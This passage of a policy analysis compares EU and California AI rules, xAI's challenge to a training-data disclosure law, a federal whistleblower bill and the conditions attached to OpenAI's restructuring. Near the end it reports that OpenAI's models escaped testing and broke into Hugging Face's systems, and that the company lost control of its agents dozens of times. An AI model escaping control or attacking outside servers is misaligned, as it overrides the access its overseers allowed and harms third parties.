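The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients. According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she said the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

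The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some had not published the required summary of their training data, although this duty, which has the widest coverage in the Act, had applied to new models for a year. The Commission's template for the summary asks for the main sources of data, including the web domains that a developer scraped most heavily. Euractiv found that many developers had given only sketchy information or none before anyone could fine them.

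Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that mandates like the EU's and California's do not reveal the practices, standards and reasoning that shape AI systems. A developer could publish a complete summary, listing every source it used, without explaining, for example, why it filtered out some material.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July tested the incident rules just before the Commission could enforce them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) recounts that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv had reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI sent the notice after its public announcement. Either way, the EU's rules appear to have led to an official report of an incident that California's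 rules did not require anyone to report.

It is less certain that OpenAI had to send one. The models were in internal testing, and the Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. But the guidelines treat everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as a single model from the start of that run. If the two models came from the same run as a product already on sale in Europe, the duty to report applied to them.

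In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their models under control and warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. But the most visible enforcement so far has been requests for information. Providers submit notifications through a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so outsiders can't easily tell how often providers have tried to rebut the presumption.

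Access to documents may not be enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that providers still largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. The dispute in California over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why this matters, since OpenAI judged its model's autonomy with tests it considered imperfect. The AI Office is better placed than California to address the problem because it can run its own evaluations.

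Lawmakers have amended the Act since it passed, mostly outside its rules for general-purpose models. A 2026 package called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, and added a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. It did not change Article 51, which contains the 10^25 presumption and the power to designate models.

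### Capable models below 10^25

SB 53 does not cover a world-leading model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, and neither AB 1 nor Anthropic's framework would. The EU has two ways to cover such a model.

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The European Union's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, and its reach among businesses and other users. The additional duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, which can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

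The other way needs no decision by the Commission. A model belongs in the heavier tier if it has high-impact capabilities, and passing 10^25 only creates a presumption that it does. As the guidelines interpret the Act, the company with the 8 × 10^24 model would owe the heavier duties as soon as the model matched the most advanced ones. But it would not have to notify anyone, because for now the guidelines require notification only when a model passes 10^25 or when a company heavily modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A company that did not notify would be breaking the law only if the Commission could later prove how capable its model had been.

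The Act closes the legal gap in SB 53, but the regulator has to find the frontier-level models trained with less than 10^25 operations. There are probably still few of them, and finding a well-known one is manageable because its benchmark results are public and its customers can complain. The basic tier also lets the AI Office demand the model's documentation, including the compute figure and test results. An open-source provider may be exempt from keeping that documentation, but the AI Office can download the model and test it.

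Time and staff are harder to find. Designation will usually come after release, which is too late to prevent copying of an open-weight model. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Kumar and Manning expect at least 103 models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028. A unit that size will struggle to examine those models closely and also search for strong ones below the threshold.

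Designation also can't cover every dangerous small model, because a model must be equivalent to the most advanced general-purpose models to qualify. A specialised model for designing biological molecules would probably not be general-purpose, so neither tier would cover it, however dangerous it was. Newsom worried about this kind of model when he vetoed SB 1047.

The Commission could fix the notification problem without new legislation. Article 51 lets it add benchmarks and indicators to the compute threshold through a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself and Parliament or the member states can block. The guidelines suggest that such an act could create another trigger for notification. If the act set a threshold score on a demanding set of tests, the developer of a small model that reached it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that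 relying on capability tests gives companies a reason not to test, so the Commission would also have to require the tests or run them itself.

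## Disclosure and whistleblower rules with no size threshold

The EU's duty to publish a summary of training data largely does not apply to models trained with less than 10^23 operations. California's AB 2013 imposes a similar duty but has no size threshold. It covers nearly every generative AI system offered to Californians, from ChatGPT to a student's free chatbot. Governor Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A bill in Congress would protect people who report dangers from AI, whatever the size of the company they work for.

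### Who must publish, and what

AB 2013 defines a developer as any person, company, or state or local agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for members of the public to use, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). An update is a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it, and fine-tuning can be enough. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. It has no general exemption for open-weight models, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

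All four invented firms would have to comply if they offered generative AI to the public. Firm D, which fine-tunes another company's model, is a developer under this law if its changes are material, but its disclosure duties are less clear. The law requires documentation of the data "used by the developer" for training, which suggests only D's own data. But the summary must describe the datasets used in the system's development, which could include the original developer's datasets, and D may have no way of knowing what those were.

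AB 2013 doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, because the public can't use them. It also exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft, and national security or defence systems available only to federal bodies.

A covered developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website before each release or substantial modification. The summary has to address twelve subjects:

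- where the data came from or who owns it, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- how many data points there are, of what types, and how they serve the system's purpose
- whether the data includes intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information
- whether and why the developer cleaned or altered the data
- when it collected the data and first used it
- whether it used synthetic data.

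AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and that the state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor compliance. That law treats any unlawful business practice as unfair competition and allows the Attorney General and some local prosecutors to seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, which a user of a free chatbot would find hard to show.

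### What the companies published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* takes up about a page and covers all the company's systems together.

| Subject | OpenAI's answer | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, synthetic data | The name of any dataset, website or partner |
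| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and audiovisual content | Whether that means 2 trillion or 200 trillion |
| Intellectual property | Some data may be under copyright and some is in the public domain | Whose work it is, or how much of the total |
| Cleaning | A variety of techniques to improve performance and accuracy | What OpenAI removed |
| Collection | From about 2018, and continuing | When the data for any particular model ends |
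| First use | 2021 | Which system used it |

The last date presumably refers only to the systems that the law covers, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The law requires documentation before each new release, but one statement covers everything, so nobody can use it to compare two OpenAI models.

Anthropic's statement has more structure and explanation. The law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compares the two statements and finds Anthropic more forthcoming about how it collects public data, which it does with a general-purpose web crawler. Anthropic also describes personal information as "incidentally" present and lists ways it tries to keep it out of its models' answers. But it doesn't name any specific datasets either. Goodwin expects other developers to model their statements on these two.

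Inflection AI, a much smaller developer, lists datasets made with "synthetic distilled data" among its proprietary data in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025). Laws with compute thresholds often miss distillation, but a disclosure rule with no threshold can at least reveal that a company uses it. If the law also required the company to name the model it distilled from, officials could judge whether the distilled model deserved a closer look.

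An illustrator can learn almost nothing from these statements about whether a model was trained on their drawings. A business customer can learn slightly more, for example that OpenAI may train on users' content unless they opt out. The law is probably partly to blame, because it requires a summary without specifying how general it may be, and companies have an obvious reason to choose the most general version their lawyers will accept.

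### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California's Attorney General over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It argued that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it during the case. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

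A trade secret is information that a company keeps secret and that has value because competitors don't have it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. xAI says its trade secret is its choice of datasets and how it uses them. It has told the appeals court that even a partial description of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

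Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, separates two versions of the claim. Under the bolder version, the law is an outright seizure, and Hattingh knows of nobody who has won such a case over trade secrets. Under the more conventional version, a court would weigh the economic harm to xAI, the public purpose of the disclosure, and whether xAI reasonably expected to keep the information secret.

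Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would do much harm. If xAI had invented a better way to filter data, for example, it could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the method. xAI's claim about its expectations also looks weak. Monsanto won only for the years in which federal law guaranteed the confidentiality of its data, and xAI had no such guarantee. But xAI has a good point about timing, because a company that dislikes the law can keep its next system out of California but can't undo a release from before the law existed.

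On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction against California's AI training data law. He found that xAI was entitled to sue, because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but that its trade-secret claim was too abstract (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). He criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI may be able to fix this later in the case by showing the judge its secrets under seal.

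xAI has since made some of its training information public in Europe. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which follows the EU's template, puts the model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens. The company also reports using all six of the template's categories of sources, according to Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. It can hardly claim now that those facts about Grok 4.5 are secret, though this doesn't settle whether California may demand anything more specific.

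### The compelled-speech argument

A law that requires a company to publish something regulates its speech, so the First Amendment applies. The outcome depends heavily on which of three standards a court uses. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes them.

| Standard | What the government must show | Position in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive | xAI wants it |
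| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal applied it |
| *Zauderer* review (1985) | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive | California and its supporters want it |

The two easier standards apply only to commercial speech. xAI argues that a training-data summary isn't commercial speech because it doesn't propose a sale and the company has no economic reason to publish it. LASST, a nonprofit that supports California in the case, replies that food producers have no economic reason to disclose saturated fat either. LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label and notes that xAI compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets.

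xAI also argues that California wants to influence what its models say by targeting data that the state considers biased. Bernal rejected this because the remark about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and nothing in the law regulates a model's output. Long extracts from his order appear in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He found that the summaries are probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between AI models. A doctor might reasonably want to know, for example, whether a model trained on medical data.

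He was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the intermediate standard because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. Under that standard, xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", which is not enough for an injunction. He also thought the law was probably clear enough, because it follows the vague phrase "high-level summary" with a list of specific subjects. He left open Firm D's question, whether a developer must describe the data behind systems it licenses from others, because xAI had not shown that it licensed any.

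Bernal left room for xAI to win later by proving either that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands more than it needs to. California could find it hard to answer both arguments, because more detailed summaries would be more useful but also more burdensome. Statements as general as OpenAI's may become evidence for xAI.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The trial court has paused its proceedings until the appeal is decided, and the law remains in force, including against xAI.

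### How much detail a disclosure law can demand

The only question before the Ninth Circuit is whether xAI should get temporary relief, so the court could decide the appeal narrowly. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling that strict scrutiny applies could threaten SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Such a ruling would not bind federal courts in those two states, but companies there could cite it. A spokesperson for ARI, which signed LASST's brief, said xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

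Even if California wins, earlier cases suggest that a state can more safely require companies to disclose facts than opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation, and another that required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children. It has also rejected mandatory cancer warnings where scientists disagreed about the risk. But in 2019 it upheld a local rule that made shops warn customers about radiation from mobile phones. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts about a product and avoid forcing companies to adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

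On this test, AB 2013 is easier to defend than SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose facts such as whether they licensed their data. SB 53 requires some facts too, such as a model's release date, but it also requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, a subject on which experts disagree sharply. A company could compare that requirement to the law on risks to children. California could reasonably reply that SB 53 concerns dangers from the developer's own product rather than other people's speech, and that developers write their frameworks in their own words. Still, the parts of SB 53 that matter most for safety look more exposed to a speech challenge than anything in AB 2013.

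SB 53 lets companies withhold trade secrets, whereas AB 2013 has no such exception. Hattingh also thinks courts will see a stronger public interest in preventing mass deaths than in describing datasets. However, an exception for trade secrets has a drawback, because the company makes the first decision about what is secret.

If California amended AB 2013 to require the name of every dataset and its share of the total, the summaries would become much more useful to an illustrator or a safety researcher. Rivals would also learn a good deal about how to copy the model, which would strengthen both of xAI's main arguments. A legislature that wants this much detail would face less legal risk if it had companies send it confidentially to a regulator and publish only a summary. Hattingh accepts that this could satisfy part of the public interest, and the EU does roughly the same with its technical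 documentation.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Employees often know what a published summary leaves out. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would forbid employers to punish employees who report that information. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and members of the House introduced a companion bill the same day. The Senate bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

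S. 1792 protects independent contractors as well as employees, and its coverage doesn't depend on compute or revenue. It protects reports made inside the company or to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress (PolicySoup, *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview*). A worker who went straight to a newspaper would apparently have no protection.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology. The second includes breaches of federal law and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Covering those failures matters because few laws limit what an AI developer may build. In a letter published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower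 Protection Act*, the bill's supporters point out that past whistleblowers often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

A worker whose employer retaliated could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court. CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists the remedies as reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for damages. Employers could not use a contract or a mandatory arbitration clause to make workers give up these rights. Congress has passed similar laws for other industries, including nuclear energy in 1978.

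The bill would make a large difference at firm B, which SB 53's whistleblower rules do not cover because it has no model above 10^26 operations. California's general whistleblower law applies there, but it protects only people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law.

| What B's researcher tells a federal agency | Protection now | Under the federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| B lied to customers about its safety tests | Yes, because deceiving customers is illegal | Yes |
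| B's model could help someone make a biological weapon, and managers have ignored the warning | Doubtful, unless B has broken some law | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| B stores its model's weights where a foreign spy could easily steal them | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes |

A compute threshold has little purpose here, because protecting the researcher costs B nothing unless it retaliates.

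### The price of covering everyone

A law that covers developers of every size has to keep its duties light, as AB 2013 does, or apply them only in specific circumstances, such as when an employer wants to fire someone for reporting a danger. Suppose three people fine-tune an open model to write wedding speeches and sell it online. They can write a one-page data summary in an afternoon, though they might have to revise it after each material update. They could not run the tests or write the risk assessments that a large laboratory does, and the public has little reason to want them for a product like this.

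California's SB 942, signed in September 2024, bases its threshold on users rather than compute. It covers providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, and a 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026. These providers must offer a free tool for detecting images, video and audio made by their systems and embed hidden markers in that content. A user threshold makes sense for this purpose because a popular image generator can spread more fakes than an obscure one, but it would be a poor test for catastrophic risk, since a model that helps design viruses could be very dangerous with only fifty users.

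AB 2013 could cover that model, unlike SB 53 and probably the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It defines generative AI broadly enough to arguably include a system that produces new biological sequences resembling those in its training data. A developer that offered the system to the public would have to describe its data sources and explain any cleaning of the data. An honest summary might reveal that the developer had trained the system on the genomes of dangerous viruses, or had deliberately removed them.

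AB 2013 has only a slight connection to catastrophic risk from general-purpose models. Hattingh suggests that information about data sources could help outsiders assess whether someone had planted material to make a model behave unsafely in certain circumstances. It could also help them judge whether test questions had leaked into the training data, which would make safety results less reliable. Both would require far more detail than OpenAI or Anthropic has published. The law doesn't require developers to disclose what a model can do, how well they protect it or whether anyone has tested it.

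The federal whistleblower bill addresses catastrophic risk much more directly, since it would protect a worker at a company of any size who reported a danger of mass death. But workers can only report what they already know. If firm B never tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon, its researchers may have nothing specific enough to report, and neither the bill nor AB 2013 would require B to run the test.

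## OpenAI's conversion and the public-benefit conditions attached to it

Disclosure and whistleblower laws can reveal a danger, but they don't give anyone the power to stop a release. OpenAI's safety committee has that power, and in October 2025 the company promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee would keep it. They could demand this because OpenAI began as a charity, and charity law applies regardless of the size of an organisation's models. The conditions they obtained go well beyond Delaware's law on public benefit corporations (PBCs), which requires little by itself.

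### How a Delaware public benefit corporation works

Under sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a Delaware company becomes a PBC by naming one or more public benefits in its charter. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of a negative one, on people or interests other than the stockholders as such. A company may name a benefit as broad as the welfare of humanity.

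Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named public benefit. It doesn't say how much weight each should get. Directors satisfy the duty if they inform themselves, have nothing personal to gain, and reach a decision that some sensible person could approve. A board would probably comply even if it released a somewhat risky model because it expected large profits, as long as it had read its staff's safety tests and had no personal stake in the outcome.

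Under section 366, the company must send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on its goals for the public benefit, how it measures progress, and how well it has done. The board chooses both the goals and the measures. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

Section 367 lets stockholders sue over the balancing duty only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the $800 billion valuation that came up in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a listing would lower the required stake from $16 billion to $2 million. But few investors would sue to make their own company less profitable, and some might instead claim that the directors had given profit too little weight.

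Members of the public can't sue to enforce this duty. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so a company can name all of humanity as its beneficiary without giving anyone a claim on that basis. These sections give regulators no role either.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. The court order in *Musk v. Altman*, published on FindLaw, describes what happened next. Musk gave about $38 million, but by 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the research. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary whose investors could earn only a capped return. It then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft agreed to invest $1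 billion that year and $10 billion more in January 2023.

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After pressure from Jennings and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and it restructured on that basis in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the for-profit arm would become OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns about a quarter of the company, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

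Delaware and California had a say because any charity, whether it runs an AI lab or a museum, must keep using its assets for its charitable purpose. When a charity hands a valuable business to investors, the state can ask whether it got a fair price and whether the purpose will survive. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". California's charity statute also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

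Charity law therefore gives the public a representative that PBC law does not. It also gave the attorneys general leverage, because an objection from either could have delayed a restructuring that OpenAI's investors wanted.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Jennings listed her conditions when she announced that she would not object. Bonta's are in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), which both sides signed and dated 27 October 2025. The two sets largely overlap.

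The most unusual condition is that the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI agreed to put this restriction in the new company's charter, where it replaces the directors' usual balancing duty on these subjects. A stockholder might argue that the restriction conflicts with section 365, which imposes that duty, and no court appears to have ruled on this.

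Suppose a lab's board could delay a release by three months for more testing, at a cost of $2 billion in revenue. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $2 billion against the danger and decide to release. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count the revenue as a gain for investors. But they could argue that it would pay for research that benefits humanity, or that a delay would help a less careful rival, and a court would struggle to distinguish this reasoning from a commercial motive.

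The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, not the company. It oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models, and can require precautions or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings. The agreement also requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety, and OpenAI must send that contract to Bonta's office.

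The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of stock. Its board may decide to give the stock up, but the foundation must notify California at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material reduction in the foundation's rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Bonta can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review such a change. California's notice requirement doesn't mention the charter's rule on safety decisions, although Delaware separately requires advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

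### Which conditions are binding

The California agreement looks like an enforceable contract. A court in San Francisco resolves disputes under it, and neither side can end it alone. It sets no fines, so Bonta would have to ask the court to order OpenAI to comply, or argue that his promise not to object no longer binds him because OpenAI gave him inaccurate information. Delaware's announcement describes "commitments" but no procedure for enforcing them, so Jennings would presumably rely on her general powers over charities.

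| Condition or promise | Where it comes from | How firmly it binds OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | Special stock and the agreement | Firmly, while the foundation keeps the stock |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The company's charter | Firmly in form, but a breach is hard to prove |
| The safety committee can halt a release | A resolution of the foundation's board and the agreement | The power is real, but the committee has no specific duty to use it |
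| 21 days' notice to California | The agreement | Firmly, but it gives the state no veto |
| A public report on progress towards the mission, at least once a year | The agreement | OpenAI must publish it but largely decides what goes in |
| Measures to reduce risks "to teens and others" | The agreement | Weakly, because it names no measure |
| Slower model development after the Hugging Face intrusion | A company statement in August 2026 | A promise only |

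Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported the last of these, and OpenAI could drop it without breaking the agreement.

Public statements can make a condition sound firmer than it is. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) announced "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". But the agreement makes that commitment subject to the directors' other duties, and its notice clause allows for the possibility that OpenAI might leave.

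### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in federal court on 5 August 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned the charity he funded into a business for private gain. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to immediately block the conversion. Fortune (2025) reported that she thought the case would depend on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, meaning property that its holder may use only for a particular charitable purpose.

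OpenAI argued that a donor can't enforce such a trust. In California, only the Attorney General could do so until 1964, when the state's supreme court allowed suits by people with a special interest in a trust. After a hearing in January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor like Musk has such an interest and let the case go to trial.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, so it never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on profit. According to Michigan Public (2026), the jury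 thought Musk had noticed the events he complained of more than three years before he sued.

The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers said she would accept its verdict, and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that a written ruling would follow. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. The appeals court has apparently not ruled.

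Musk's challenge to OpenAI's structure therefore failed because of timing, and whether a charitable trust existed remains undecided. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had given his money without conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed. A judgment granting these requests would have undone the arrangement that the attorneys general had accepted less than seven months earlier.

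Gonzalez Rogers's ruling on who can sue may help donors to other charities more than it helps OpenAI's donors, because anyone else who funded OpenAI in its early years would probably face the same time limit if they sued over the conversion. The two attorneys general are therefore the outsiders most likely to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose.

### What the states did after the Hugging Face intrusion

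Both attorneys general began investigating after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Bonta announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had also served a subpoena. Jennings has apparently announced no result.

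Bonta sued on 16 November, and the case is pending. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, names both the foundation and the company as defendants. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that they had escaped. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

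The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither depends on OpenAI's history as a charity, and Bonta could use both against any developer whose agents attacked someone else's servers. Unfair competition law also provides civil penalties, which the 2025 agreement does not, and lets him prove that a public statement was misleading without proving what any director was thinking.

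The lawsuit might still produce evidence for a claim under the agreement. Bonta accuses OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", which is close to what the charter forbids. But the charter's rule applies to directors and members of the safety committee. If engineers chose a weak testing environment to save time and the board never discussed it, no director would have weighed profit against safety, so the rule would be hard to apply.

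California also seems to have received little useful information under the agreement. OpenAI promised to provide timely information about its operations and to hold meetings quarterly with the company's senior staff and twice a year with foundation directors. Yet Bonta had to issue subpoenas, and he complains that OpenAI answered them with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

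States with no such agreement could also demand documents. Alabama issued a subpoena over the same intrusion (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 42 attorneys general was already investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, June 2026).

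### Two boards with mostly the same members

The agreement gave OpenAI a year to ensure that one foundation director besides Kolter did not also sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics on the agreement's first anniversary, concludes that the appointment met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

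Even the minimum is open to argument under California's text, which refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit). That could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025, which Christiano was not. Delaware's version requires only two foundation directors who are not on the company's board, and Christiano and Kolter clearly satisfy it.

The foundation is unlikely to sue the company's directors for neglecting the public benefit, because nine of its own 11 directors also sit on the company's board and would be potential defendants. It could easily meet the 2% ownership test for bringing such a suit, since it holds about a quarter of the shares.

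Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That overlooks an attempt in 2023, when the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive. But he soon returned, which suggests that legal control may not be enough for a board to enforce its decisions.

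Critics also doubt that a few part-time directors can supervise safety at a company of this size. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on dangerous capabilities, shortly before the Hugging Face intrusion. It also says the agreement requires the foundation to staff the safety committee properly, but the agreement contains no such clause. The closest clause requires the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the staff and technology the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. The foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The committee could therefore get expert help if the foundation asked for it.

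Directors' personal investments are another concern. According to the same critics, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement, while Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras. Owning shares in a supplier doesn't prove wrongdoing, but section 365 protects only disinterested decisions. A director who owned shares in a supplier and voted on its contract could therefore lose that protection if the decision also involved balancing profit against public benefit.

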